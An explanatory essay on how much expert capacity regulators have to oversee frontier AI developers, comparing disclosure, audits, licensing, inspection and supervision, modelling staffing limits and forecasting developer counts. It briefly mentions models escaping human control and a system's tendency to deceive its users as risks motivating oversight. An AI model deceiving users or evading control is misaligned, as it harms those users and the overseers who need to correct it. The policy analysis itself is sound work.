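# Regulatory monitoring capacity and the number of frontier AI developers

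## Frontier developers, their regulators and the forms oversight takes

Regulatory monitoring capacity is the expert staff time, legal powers, access and money a regulator can use to check what firms do. In AI policy, it matters mainly for frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer with little human help. Governments worry that the most capable models could help people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, or could escape human control. Checking on these risks takes people who understand the technology, and governments employ few of them. Much of the debate over AI regulation is therefore about how many companies those people would have to watch.

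### From training to use

To build a frontier model, a developer and the data workers it hires collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, then clean and filter them. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from these examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers own the chips and others rent them from cloud companies. Policymakers often measure the effort in compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Post-training then shapes the raw model for particular tasks, for example by rewarding good answers. Few companies develop a leading system from scratch because doing so costs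 hundreds of millions of dollars.

The developer's staff start using the model once training ends, and often before. They may have it write code or help with research on its successor. A model can leak or misbehave inside the company just as it can outside, but outsiders know very little about this internal use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. The public version is usually a larger system that combines the model with a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains GPT models.

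The developer then has two main ways to release the model. It can keep the model on computers it controls and let customers send requests through an interface, which allows it to watch for misuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Or it can publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone may download, run and modify. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily and run it unmonitored.

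A downstream developer fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that another company trained, as when a medical start-up trains it further on X-ray images. A deployer uses a model in its own product or operations, as when a bank runs its customer-service chat on another company's model. Meanwhile, the frontier developer keeps updating its released models, so the model a customer uses in June may differ from the one that testers examined in March.

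### The public bodies

Only a few public bodies deal specifically with frontier developers. The US government's testing centre, CAISSI (called CAISI until 2026), makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models for risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests frontier models. It also houses the secretariat of the international safety report, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, applies the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

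The US states of California, New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI. In California, developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue those who break the law. New York has given oversight to an office in its Department of Financial Services.

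### Forms of oversight

Suppose a frontier developer called Larkfield has just trained a new model. Its testers find that the model, with the right tools and enough time, can sometimes break into the control software of a water utility. They cannot tell how often it would succeed outside the laboratory, or whether the filters on the finished product would stop a determined user. Larkfield's engineers already use the model every day, and the company wants to sell access to it in six weeks. The form of oversight determines what happens next.

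Under a disclosure rule, Larkfield must publish or file information such as how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what precautions it takes. It takes an official fairly little work to establish which companies the rule covers and whether their documents are complete. Finding out whether a document is true, or whether the tests were any good, is harder. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, which drew on expert workshops from 2023, Toner and Fist recommended starting with disclosure. They suggested a register in which developers would report each model's training compute, performance and main design features, along with their security and risk practices. They thought stricter duties premature, partly because nobody had settled on good practice and partly because agencies lacked the capacity to apply them. Lawmakers have largely taken this approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes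 an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will manage risks as their models improve. Under a disclosure rule, Larkfield might include a paragraph on the water-utility result in its filing, and the sale would go ahead on schedule.

In an audit, a third party independent of both government and developer compares Larkfield's tests and safeguards with an agreed standard or with Larkfield's own published promises. Officials then don't need to understand the water-utility test themselves, but they do need to know whether the auditor understands it and is independent enough to displease a paying client. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a version in which private bodies under government oversight would certify developers who opt in, and those developers would gain protection from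 lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Audits are now becoming less optional in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group, the SI Force, has set December 31, 2026 as the deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

Under licensing, Larkfield may not release the model until a regulator has approved it, and a stricter law could require approval before training too. An official must then decide whether the model is safe enough to sell, a question Larkfield's own testers could not answer. The company may submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, but someone in government must be able to find its flaws, and do so quickly, because Larkfield loses sales during the review. If the licence covered only release, the engineers could still use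 the model in-house. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The advocacy group ARI describes that approach more harshly in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, writing that the administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified.

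Inspection means sending an official to examine a company on site. At Larkfield, an inspector could read the raw test logs, compare them with the published summary and ask the engineers who has access to the weights. The inspector would need a legal right of entry and enough expertise to know which logs to ask for. An inspector may visit once a year, or the regulator may post a resident inspector who works permanently at the site. The closest equivalent in AI policy is the embedded evaluator, a government or outside evaluator who works inside the company with continuing access to its models, records and staff. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a more intensive regime in nuclear power, where plants need site-specific operating licences and undergo continuous inspection, and staff need security clearances and formal training.

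Supervision gives officials more freedom than any of these. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes it as the power to obtain inside information without a formal investigation, combined with discretion to act on it. The approach comes from banking, where supervisors read internal risk assessments, interview employees at all levels and examine new products before they reach the market. A supervisor at Larkfield might hear of the water-utility result the week it came in, sit in on the meeting about the release date and ask for another month of tests. If the company refused, the supervisor could order a delay, even if no rule about water utilities existed. Wills proposes that the law bar developers from certain activities, such as training above a compute threshold, unless they submit to supervision.

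This flexibility makes oversight depend on the judgement of individual officials. Wills accepts that they may act arbitrarily, or grow deferential towards an industry that pays far better than the state. Companies may find it hard to know what compliance requires. And an agency that holds the secrets of every frontier developer is an attractive target for hackers. Wills thinks careful design and hiring can contain these problems. That may be right, but the whole scheme then depends on good staff, and governments are short of them.

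Incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong. If an attacker used Larkfield's model to cut off a town's water, investigators would need to hear of the event, obtain records from everyone involved and work out the cause, which might lie with Larkfield, with a deployer that switched off a filter or with the utility's own software. Their workload depends mostly on the number and difficulty of incidents, and much less on the number of developers. The harm has usually happened by then, though investigators can learn the same lesson from a near miss during testing, with less harm. CAISSI has issued guidance on incident readiness and response during training and evaluation, which NIST presents as a set of key practices.

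Real proposals mix these forms. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would make large frontier developers publish and follow plans for addressing catastrophic risk, report safety incidents and submit to third-party audits. It would enforce these duties through civil penalties and court orders, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

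### Rules about models, companies and uses

A legislator must also decide whether a rule applies to companies, models or uses, and this choice largely determines how many things the regulator has to watch. Suppose Larkfield trained four large models last year, shipped thirty updates to them and sold access to 20,000 businesses. A company-based rule gives the regulator one thing to oversee. A model-based rule gives it four, or thirty-four if each update counts as a new model. A use-based rule gives it at least 20,000, because each business that puts the model to a covered use has its own duties.

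California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was model-based. It covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that compute is a poor guide to danger and is getting worse. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and that almost certainly would have fallen outside the bill. Compute is also hard to count, because it is unclear whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data or to repeat work after a training run crashes. Developers would have reason to choose the answers that kept them just under the threshold, and regulators would then spend scarce staff time checking the calculations.

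The term "frontier" is also ambiguous. Toner and Fist distinguish models at or beyond the current cutting edge from models above a fixed level of risk. The group near the cutting edge can stay small because the cutting edge moves, but more models pass a fixed risk level every year as the technology improves. The EU's AI Act tries to avoid this growth by defining high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models and allowing the Commission to amend the thresholds, as the Center for Data Innovation explains.

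Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a use-based rule is HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users, except users that count as small businesses, whenever an AI system could materially affect a consumer's access to such things as jobs, loans or insurance. On their reading, an employer might have needed an assessment merely to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm determines who sees the post. They add that users are badly placed to address dangers that arise in training, such as a system's tendency to deceive the people using it. This is a fair point about frontier risks, but it applies less to harms such as algorithmic discrimination. Toner and Fist note that these harms do not come mainly from the most advanced systems, so frontier rules would miss them.

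Ball and Ramakrishnan favour company-based rules. Their sample text would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI, and they estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier firms. They compare these firms with banks, where an internal failure can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs seldom become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so it makes sense to regulate them one product at a time. Company-based rules can also address dangers that aren't tied to a single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a thief stealing a training method. A law could combine the approaches by using a model's training compute to decide which companies to cover, then imposing duties on the whole company.

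Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think a company could stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. They point out that banking law already has tests for common control, and they argue that so few companies could plausibly be at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. They take more seriously the objection that a rule for the biggest spenders will miss dangerous capabilities if these spread to models well behind the frontier, and they admit that they have no very good answer to it. I think this concession matters more than they acknowledge.

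 A high spending threshold keeps the list of companies short whether or not the danger stays with the companies on it.

The amount of expert work a regulator takes on depends on the form of oversight and the target of the rule. A small office can read the safety frameworks of eight companies. Supervising those eight closely would take far more people, and licensing every model from several hundred developers would take even more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that mandatory testing before release is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, with roughly five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by private assessors. More generally, can a government oversee frontier developers closely only while there are few of them?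 If so, how much of the risk would that oversight control, given that many others can modify, deploy or download the developers' models?

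## The argument that a few developers can be overseen and hundreds cannot

The case for concentrating oversight on a few developers has four premises: close oversight requires knowledge of each firm that is hard to acquire, few experts can acquire it, the most serious risks arise at the firms the regulator would oversee, and those firms are few and known to the government. The first two imply that a regulator can closely oversee only a limited number of firms. That limit does little harm if the danger comes from a handful of companies, but it does a great deal if the danger comes from hundreds.

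Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, accept all four premises. They mention the small number of firms mainly to argue that companies with millions of customers and valuations in the billions can cope with vague rules. The small number also matters for staffing, because vague rules take a lot of work to enforce.

### Costly knowledge and scarce experts

Schuett and colleagues distinguish rules, such as a speed limit that a camera can enforce, from principles, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", which an officer can enforce only by considering the road, the weather and the car. They recommend that frontier regulation begin mostly with principles, such as a duty to keep risk at an acceptable level, because it is often unclear which specific practices would achieve this. Precise rules would quickly become outdated and would tempt companies to game them,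 as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests.

The drawback is that officials must judge each case separately. At Larkfield, the imaginary developer whose model could sometimes break into a water utility, an official would have to decide whether the company had good reasons for accepting the risk, not just confirm that a test took place. That requires understanding the company's models, its filters and how its managers make decisions. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

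What a regulator knows about a developer also goes out of date. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that users keep finding new abilities in a model after its release, by fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools or phrasing requests differently. They find new faults too. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user found a nonsense word that made it malfunction. A regulator therefore can't study a company only once. Anderljung and colleagues want regulators to be able to demand information, investigate on site and require audits, and officials need time to use each of these powers.

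Few people can do this work, and most of them are in industry. Schuett and colleagues note that developers employ many of the world's leading AI safety researchers and pay much higher salaries than other research institutions. They contrast AI regulators, who start out knowing less than the industry, with nuclear regulators, who initially knew more because the US military had developed the technology.

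Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without enough expertise enforces the law less effectively and risks capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. They suggest protections such as rotating staff between roles and making officials wait before they take jobs with regulated firms. These measures may help, but a waiting period also makes government work less attractive to engineers who hope to return to industry, which could worsen the regulator's staff shortage.

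Adding firms gives the same experts more work. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung argue that a regulator would need more resources for monitoring and enforcement if the law covered the thousands of developers who modify other companies' models. If many of them had to write safety cases, officials would have less time to examine each one, and developers might take less care over documents that nobody was likely to read closely. There might also be too few qualified people to write the safety cases. The paper does not measure these effects, but its reasoning applies to any large increase in the number of regulated firms.

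### Dangerous firms, and few of them

Close oversight of a few companies makes sense only if the danger comes from those companies. Two points favour watching the developer. Schuett and colleagues expect frontier systems to pose the largest and least understood risks, and want lighter regulation for the vast majority of AI. Anderljung and colleagues add that a model can do harm before its public release, because thieves can steal it and staff already use it.

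But dangerous capabilities spread. Anderljung and colleagues report that other developers commonly reproduce or improve on a newly announced result within one or two years. It can happen much faster. In 2023, Meta gave researchers restricted access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. The gravest risks may therefore start at the overseen firms and then move elsewhere, including to fine-tuners and users of open-weight models whom the regulator does not oversee. The premise is strongest for new capabilities and for dangers inside the developer.

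People believe these firms are few because training is expensive. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, their summary of the longer paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected this cost to limit regulation to "the handful of well-resourced companies" able to pay it, with little or no burden on anyone else.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, shows how much existing law depends on there being few developers to oversee. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It also lets the Commission designate other models, but nobody can evaluate every general-purpose model in the world to find the ones that qualify. Caputo thinks regulators have probably been relying on a general sense of which companies matter. For example, they know to look at a new model from OpenAI.

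That works as long as the best models come from the largest training runs. If developers can reach the frontier by other means, such as having a model reason for longer before it answers, Caputo expects many more companies to do so. Regulators would then have more firms to watch and less idea which ones to choose. There are few frontier developers because of the current technology and its cost, and either could change without a change in the law.

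### How many firms fit

A simple formula shows where the limit on close oversight comes from. Suppose a regulator has *S* expert staff who each work *h* hours a year. They spend *F* hours on work that serves every firm at once, such as writing standards and building tests. Keeping up their knowledge of one firm takes *c* hours a year. Each firm makes *m* major decisions a year that officials must review, and each review takes *d* hours. The number of firms the regulator can oversee is then:

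N = (S·h − F) / (c + m·d)

The top line is the time left after the shared work, and the bottom line is the time each firm takes.

These figures are illustrative guesses. A regulator with 150 experts who each work 1,600 hours a year has 240,000 hours. Shared work takes 60,000, which leaves 180,000. Knowing a firm well takes 12,000 hours a year, or between seven and eight people working full time. Each firm also makes six major decisions a year, such as launching a model or starting a large training run, and reviewing each one takes 2,000 hours, about five weeks of work for ten people. Each firm therefore takes 24,000 hours a year, so the regulator has enough time to oversee seven firms.

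Changing one assumption at a time gives different answers:

| Illustrative case | Hours per firm | Firms covered |
|---|---|---|
| 150 staff, six major decisions per firm | 24,000 | 7 |
| 150 staff, twelve major decisions per firm | 36,000 | 5 |
| 300 staff, six major decisions per firm | 24,000 | 17 |
| About 1,540 staff, six major decisions per firm | 24,000 | 100 |
| 150 staff who only read and check filings | 500 | 360 |

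If developers launch models twice as often, the regulator can cover fewer firms even if no new firm enters the market. Doubling the staff more than doubles the number of firms the regulator can cover, because the shared work doesn't have to be done twice. After the shared work is staffed, each additional firm requires another 15 experts.

The last row shows that the same 150 people could read the filings of 360 firms if each firm took only 500 hours. They would know far less about each firm, but they would still be regulating it. The claim that a government cannot oversee hundreds of developers is therefore plausible only for close oversight.

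### Inspecting a sample

A regulator that cannot watch every firm can inspect some of them and punish violations heavily enough to deter the rest. Suppose it picks *K* of *N* firms at random each year, and its inspections uncover every violation at those firms. A firm that breaks a rule then has a *K*/*N* chance of being caught. If it cares only about money, it will obey when the expected penalty exceeds its gain from cheating. The penalty must therefore be greater than the gain multiplied by *N*/*K*.

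Suppose Larkfield could save $50 million by skipping a set of safety tests. If there are seven firms and the regulator inspects them all, a fine of just over $50 million is enough to deter it. If the regulator can still inspect only seven firms, the fine must exceed about $714 million when there are 100 firms and $5 billion when there are 700. If inspectors miss half the violations at the firms they inspect, all these figures double. Williams and colleagues similarly worry that some downstream developers might ignore the rules if they thought enforcement was unlikely.

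Fines are also limited because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a $30 million safeguard would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The expected benefit to society is $100 million, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But a company with assets of $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so the safeguard is worth only $10 million to the company, which saves money by going without. A larger fine would not change this, because the disaster would already have bankrupted the company.

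The regulator can partly get around this by fining companies for a missing safeguard before anything goes wrong. The expected fine then only has to exceed the $30 million a company saves by omitting the safeguard. With seven inspections among 100 firms, the fine itself would have to be about $429 million, which a $10 billion company could pay but a $200 million start-up could not. Deterrence therefore weakens as small firms enter the market, because each firm is less likely to be inspected and the necessary fine rises above what small firms could pay. Inspectors must also be able to recognise that a safeguard is missing, which is hard while experts still disagree about which safeguards work.

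Anderljung and colleagues mention other penalties, including publishing violators' names, excluding companies from the market and, in finance, criminal sentences. An excluded company still loses no more than its whole value, but prison can deter an executive whose company is already close to failure. For the worst risks, they also consider licensing, but only where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. Because experts must review every licence application, licensing brings back the staffing limit that sampling was supposed to avoid.

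### Workplace safety in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that enforces workplace safety rules, can inspect most workplaces only rarely. In fiscal year 2025, OSHA and its state counterparts had 1,651 inspectors for 12 million workplaces, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*, an account of the annual report by the AFL-CIO union federation. Of these inspectors, 618 were federal, the fewest in the agency's history. With that many, federal OSHA could inspect each workplace once every 191 years, compared with once every 84 years in 1991. There are now five OSHA inspectors per million workers, the fewest in at least 45 years, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. The AFL-CIO wants more inspectors and has reason to stress the shortage,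 but inspections would still be rare if the true interval were half as long.

If OSHA inspected workplaces at random, it would take a fine of more than $1.9 million to deter an employer who could save $10,000 by leaving a machine unguarded. In practice, OSHA responds to deaths, serious injuries and complaints, and focuses more on dangerous industries, so a reckless employer is more likely than average to be inspected. But targeting inspections this way requires good information about where the danger is. The Labor Department's inspector general has pointed to missing injury data from employers and to nearly 500 inspections that OSHA may have been barred from making, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026).

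A government can therefore regulate millions of sites while knowing very little about most of them. How well this works depends on the hazard. An unguarded saw looks much the same in any factory, so an inspector can recognise it within minutes on a first visit. Most workplace accidents also injure people at a single site, so an overlooked factory mainly endangers its own workers. A frontier developer's most serious hazards may be unfamiliar to everyone, including its own staff, and could harm people with no connection to the company. Coverage as thin as OSHA's would therefore be much harder to accept for frontier developers.

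### What sets the limit

The formula's largest figure, for close oversight of 100 developers, is about 1,540 experts, slightly fewer than the inspectors who now enforce US workplace safety rules. Governments have built agencies of this size many times. At an illustrative $400,000 per expert, including computers and overheads, the staff would cost $616 million a year, roughly on the scale of what a frontier developer spends to train a single model. The industry could pay for this through user fees, as drug companies do for much of the review of their products. These staffing and cost estimates therefore don't rule out close oversight of 100 developers.

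The harder problem is finding 1,540 suitable people. The regulated companies are competing for people with the same skills, at salaries the government would struggle to match. Hiring and training staff would take years, and the number of developers might grow faster than the agency. Recruiting less experienced people would be easier, but if they needed twice as long for each review, the 150-person regulator could oversee only five firms instead of seven. They might also approve things they should have stopped, which the formula doesn't account for.

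The number of firms a regulator can oversee could rise over time. Schuett and colleagues expect frontier regulation to become more rule-based as good practices emerge, and rules are usually cheaper to enforce than principles. Suppose the regulator spent an extra 40,000 hours a year on standard tests that halved the time for each review. With 150 staff, its capacity would rise only from 7.5 firms to 7.8, because most of the time saved would go into building the tests. With 300 staff, it would rise from 17.5 to 21. Officials also learn things at one developer that help them understand the next. The formula assumes that every firm takes the same effort to understand, so it probably understates how many firms a large, experienced agency could cover.

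Firms also differ greatly in size, so counting them is a poor way to measure the regulator's work. Suppose the regulator needs 30,000 hours to understand a large developer that makes 20 major decisions a year, and 4,000 hours to understand a small one that makes one. If reviewing each decision takes 2,000 hours, the large developer requires 70,000 hours and the small one 6,000. The regulator's 180,000 hours would cover two large developers and six small ones, or thirty small ones and no large ones. If two large developers merged but kept all their projects, the number of firms would fall by one, but the regulator would have almost as much to review. To judge whether an agency can cope, a legislator should therefore ask how many complicated decisions it will have to examine, as well as how many companies the law covers.

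A government short of experts could hire more, accept less detailed oversight or restrict entry to the market. Each choice has its own costs, so these arguments don't show that it should keep the number of developers small. Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulation can strengthen established companies and say its designers should actively work against this. A small industry can also make regulatory capture more likely. If only seven companies build frontier models, an official who hopes to move into the industry oversees every possible employer.

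### Koonin's objection

Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, doubts that this kind of regulation can control the development of AI at all. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, for example in hiring or medicine. He doubts they can stop the world from building more capable models, because AI lacks the physical features that make nuclear inspection possible. Satellites can spot an enrichment plant, and inspectors can visit it and measure its uranium, but a data centre training a language model looks much like one forecasting the weather. The methods are also public, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.

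He sees political obstacles too. Countries tend to abandon agreements when compliance becomes expensive, as he thinks they have with greenhouse gases, and AI's military advantages increase the temptation. At home, doctors, farmers and software companies that benefit from AI would resist lasting limits on its development.

Koonin also questions the comparison with banks, which is central to the case for supervision. A bank can't easily escape its supervisor because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across several countries or publish its model openly. Thousands of other actors around the world are already beyond any one supervisor's reach.

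The best reply starts with Koonin's own recommendations. He writes that the bank-examiner idea has "genuine merit" within a country. He says that frontier developers operating in the United States should keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and that a government body should have access to them. He also sees value in officials who can require a fix before a problem becomes a public crisis. These measures are close to what advocates of supervision want, and they require the same experts, because someone has to read the records and notice what is wrong with them. Koonin warns that documentation rules can turn into "compliance theater". This is more likely if officials cannot understand the documents they receive.

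His description of AI development also fits modest models better than frontier ones. He says that a bedroom can serve as a laboratory, and that dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions take part in frontier development. But few organisations can pay for the chips that a leading model needs. A warehouse full of chips is also much harder to hide than a small training run on rented computers, which may well be mistaken for weather forecasting.

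Moving abroad would also hurt a developer's business. One that left the United States would presumably still want American customers, and the government could bar it from the market. It would also need advanced chips, and Caputo notes that the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. A company that published its best model to avoid supervision would give away the product that pays for the next one. Developers can leave more easily than banks can, but less easily than Koonin suggests. Still, the threat of leaving may be enough to persuade legislators to weaken a law.

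His political objections are weaker against monitoring than against a halt to development. Regularly inspecting seven companies would not require hospitals to give up better cancer diagnosis, though delays to new models could provoke some of the same opposition.

The reply does not solve the problem of foreign developers. A domestic regulator can oversee only companies within its reach, and another country's developers may build a model with the same dangerous abilities a few months later. Koonin also fears that if rules slow Western developers but not their rivals, countries with less accountability will take the lead. How serious this is depends on how far behind the rivals are and how much delay the oversight causes. If they are a year behind and a review takes six weeks, the government gains time to prepare for the danger and the domestic developer keeps most of its lead. If they are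 only six weeks behind, the same review could eliminate the lead.

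## How many frontier developers there are, and whether the number will stay small

The fourth premise of the argument is that frontier developers are few and known to the government. In mid-2025, a careful count could give anything from one company to a dozen, depending on the definition. All of these counts are small, but some will grow much faster than others, and lawmakers have to choose a definition.

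### Counting by compute, money and ability

The EU presumes that an AI model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, looked for models above this threshold in company releases, test rankings and popular downloads. By mid-2025 it had found 33, from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of them. Seven of the developers were American and three were Chinese (ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei). The other two were Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia.

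California's law sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and almost no developers had crossed it. Epoch AI was confident about only one model, xAI's Grok-3. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold too, but called that estimate speculative.

Both counts are rough because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI often has to infer it from test scores, and when it tried this on models whose compute it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which would have put the model above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below it. Epoch AI also listed 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but might be above it. A regulator can ask developers for their compute figures, and developers must tell the Commission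 when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Counting developers by money gives a different list. California reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers raised this threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending trigger would cover a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells very little, which a revenue test exempts.

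Ball and Ramakrishnan expect legislators to revise a spending trigger less often than a compute threshold, because frontier companies change more slowly than models. But a fixed spending trigger also goes out of date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that investment in the largest training run grows about threefold a year. A developer whose research budget grew that fast would go from $100 million to $1 billion in just over two years.

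A third method is to count the developers whose models perform about as well as the best. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave examples of frontier models from eight developers as of March 2025. Three of them (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent) are Chinese, and none of the three has a model among Epoch AI's 33. A compute threshold can therefore miss developers that get unusually good results from little compute.

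This method also requires deciding how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count. In December 2026, a window of a few weeks would include little more than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A window of several months would add the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models. The gap can close quickly. Epoch AI (2026) describes Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 catching up in 2025 with US models that were only months old.

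| Definition | Developers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (Epoch AI) | 12, of which 7 American and 3 Chinese | Mid-2025 |
| At least one model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (Epoch AI) | 1, or 2 with a speculative estimate | Mid-2025 |
| US firms at the frontier (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | 5 to 10 | July 2025 |
| Makers of leading models (examples from Bommasani and colleagues) | At least 8, of which 3 Chinese | March 2025 |

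A regulator cannot send inspectors to all of these companies. Kumar and Manning point out in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that neither the EU nor the United States would apply its rules to a model that a company trains and offers only in China. A US agency could inspect the seven American developers on Epoch AI's list, and a European one could inspect Mistral. The Commission can fine foreign developers that sell in the EU, or restrict their models there, but it can't station inspectors in Beijing. Leaving Chinese developers off the regulator's list wouldn't make anyone safer, since people in Europe and America can download a Chinese open-weight model as easily as any other.

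### What the forecasts predict

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will pass each compute threshold by the end of 2028. They expect the total compute available for AI to grow about fourfold a year, and assume that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute between large and small models in roughly the proportions of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used 90% of training compute. Finally, they draw models at random until the compute runs out, and repeat this 1,000 times.

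The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The two middle columns are running totals, while the last counts only that year's new models.

| End of year | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
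| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's count fits the first row. By the middle of 2025, its 33 models had already reached the bottom of the range for that year. Including all 22 doubtful models would have brought the total to 55. Epoch AI's forecast is similar to Kumar and Manning's. It expected about 30 models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold in the coming months.

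Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models and are therefore not independent. The database leaves out many obscure models, so both forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the actual counts from 2020 to 2023, and their intervals contained every one. However, they had built the method on data from the same years, which weakens the test.

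Both forecasts count models, but a regulator that supervises companies needs a count of companies. Epoch AI's list had 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, 77 models would mean 28 developers above the EU's threshold at the end of 2026, and 165 would mean 60 at the end of 2028. The true numbers are probably lower, since OpenAI and Google add models to the total every year without adding developers. Even half as many developers would be too many for the illustrative 150-person regulator, which had time to oversee seven firms closely.

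The last column stays flat at 14 to 16 models, which looks much better for close oversight. If each leading developer releases two or three large models a year, that means five to eight developers. But the column is flat largely because of how Kumar and Manning built the forecast. The number of models near the frontier depends on how much of the year's training compute the largest model uses. At most two developers can train at that scale if it uses half, and up to twenty can if it uses a twentieth. Kumar and Manning draw this share from the same range for every year from 2025 to 2028, so the column could hardly rise or fall. In their data the share was 46% in 2020, the year of GPT-3, and about 10% in 2024. If it keeps falling, the number of frontier developers will grow.

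### Why cost pulls in both directions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects the cost of training to keep developers few enough that governance can concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Another jump of that size by 2030 would take tens of millions of chips, five gigawatts of power (about as much as the largest nuclear plants produce), and hundreds of billions of dollars, which no university or start-up could raise.

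Meanwhile, matching an existing model gets cheaper. Suppose a leading model costs $90 million to train today, and that each year the price of compute falls by a third and better training methods halve the compute needed for the same performance. A newcomer could then match today's model for $30 million next year, $10 million the year after and about $3.3 million in the third year, a sum thousands of companies can find. If spending at the frontier triples every year, the leading model will by then cost $2.4 billion, which very few companies can spend on one model. The rates are illustrative, apart from the tripling, which is Epoch AI's estimate.

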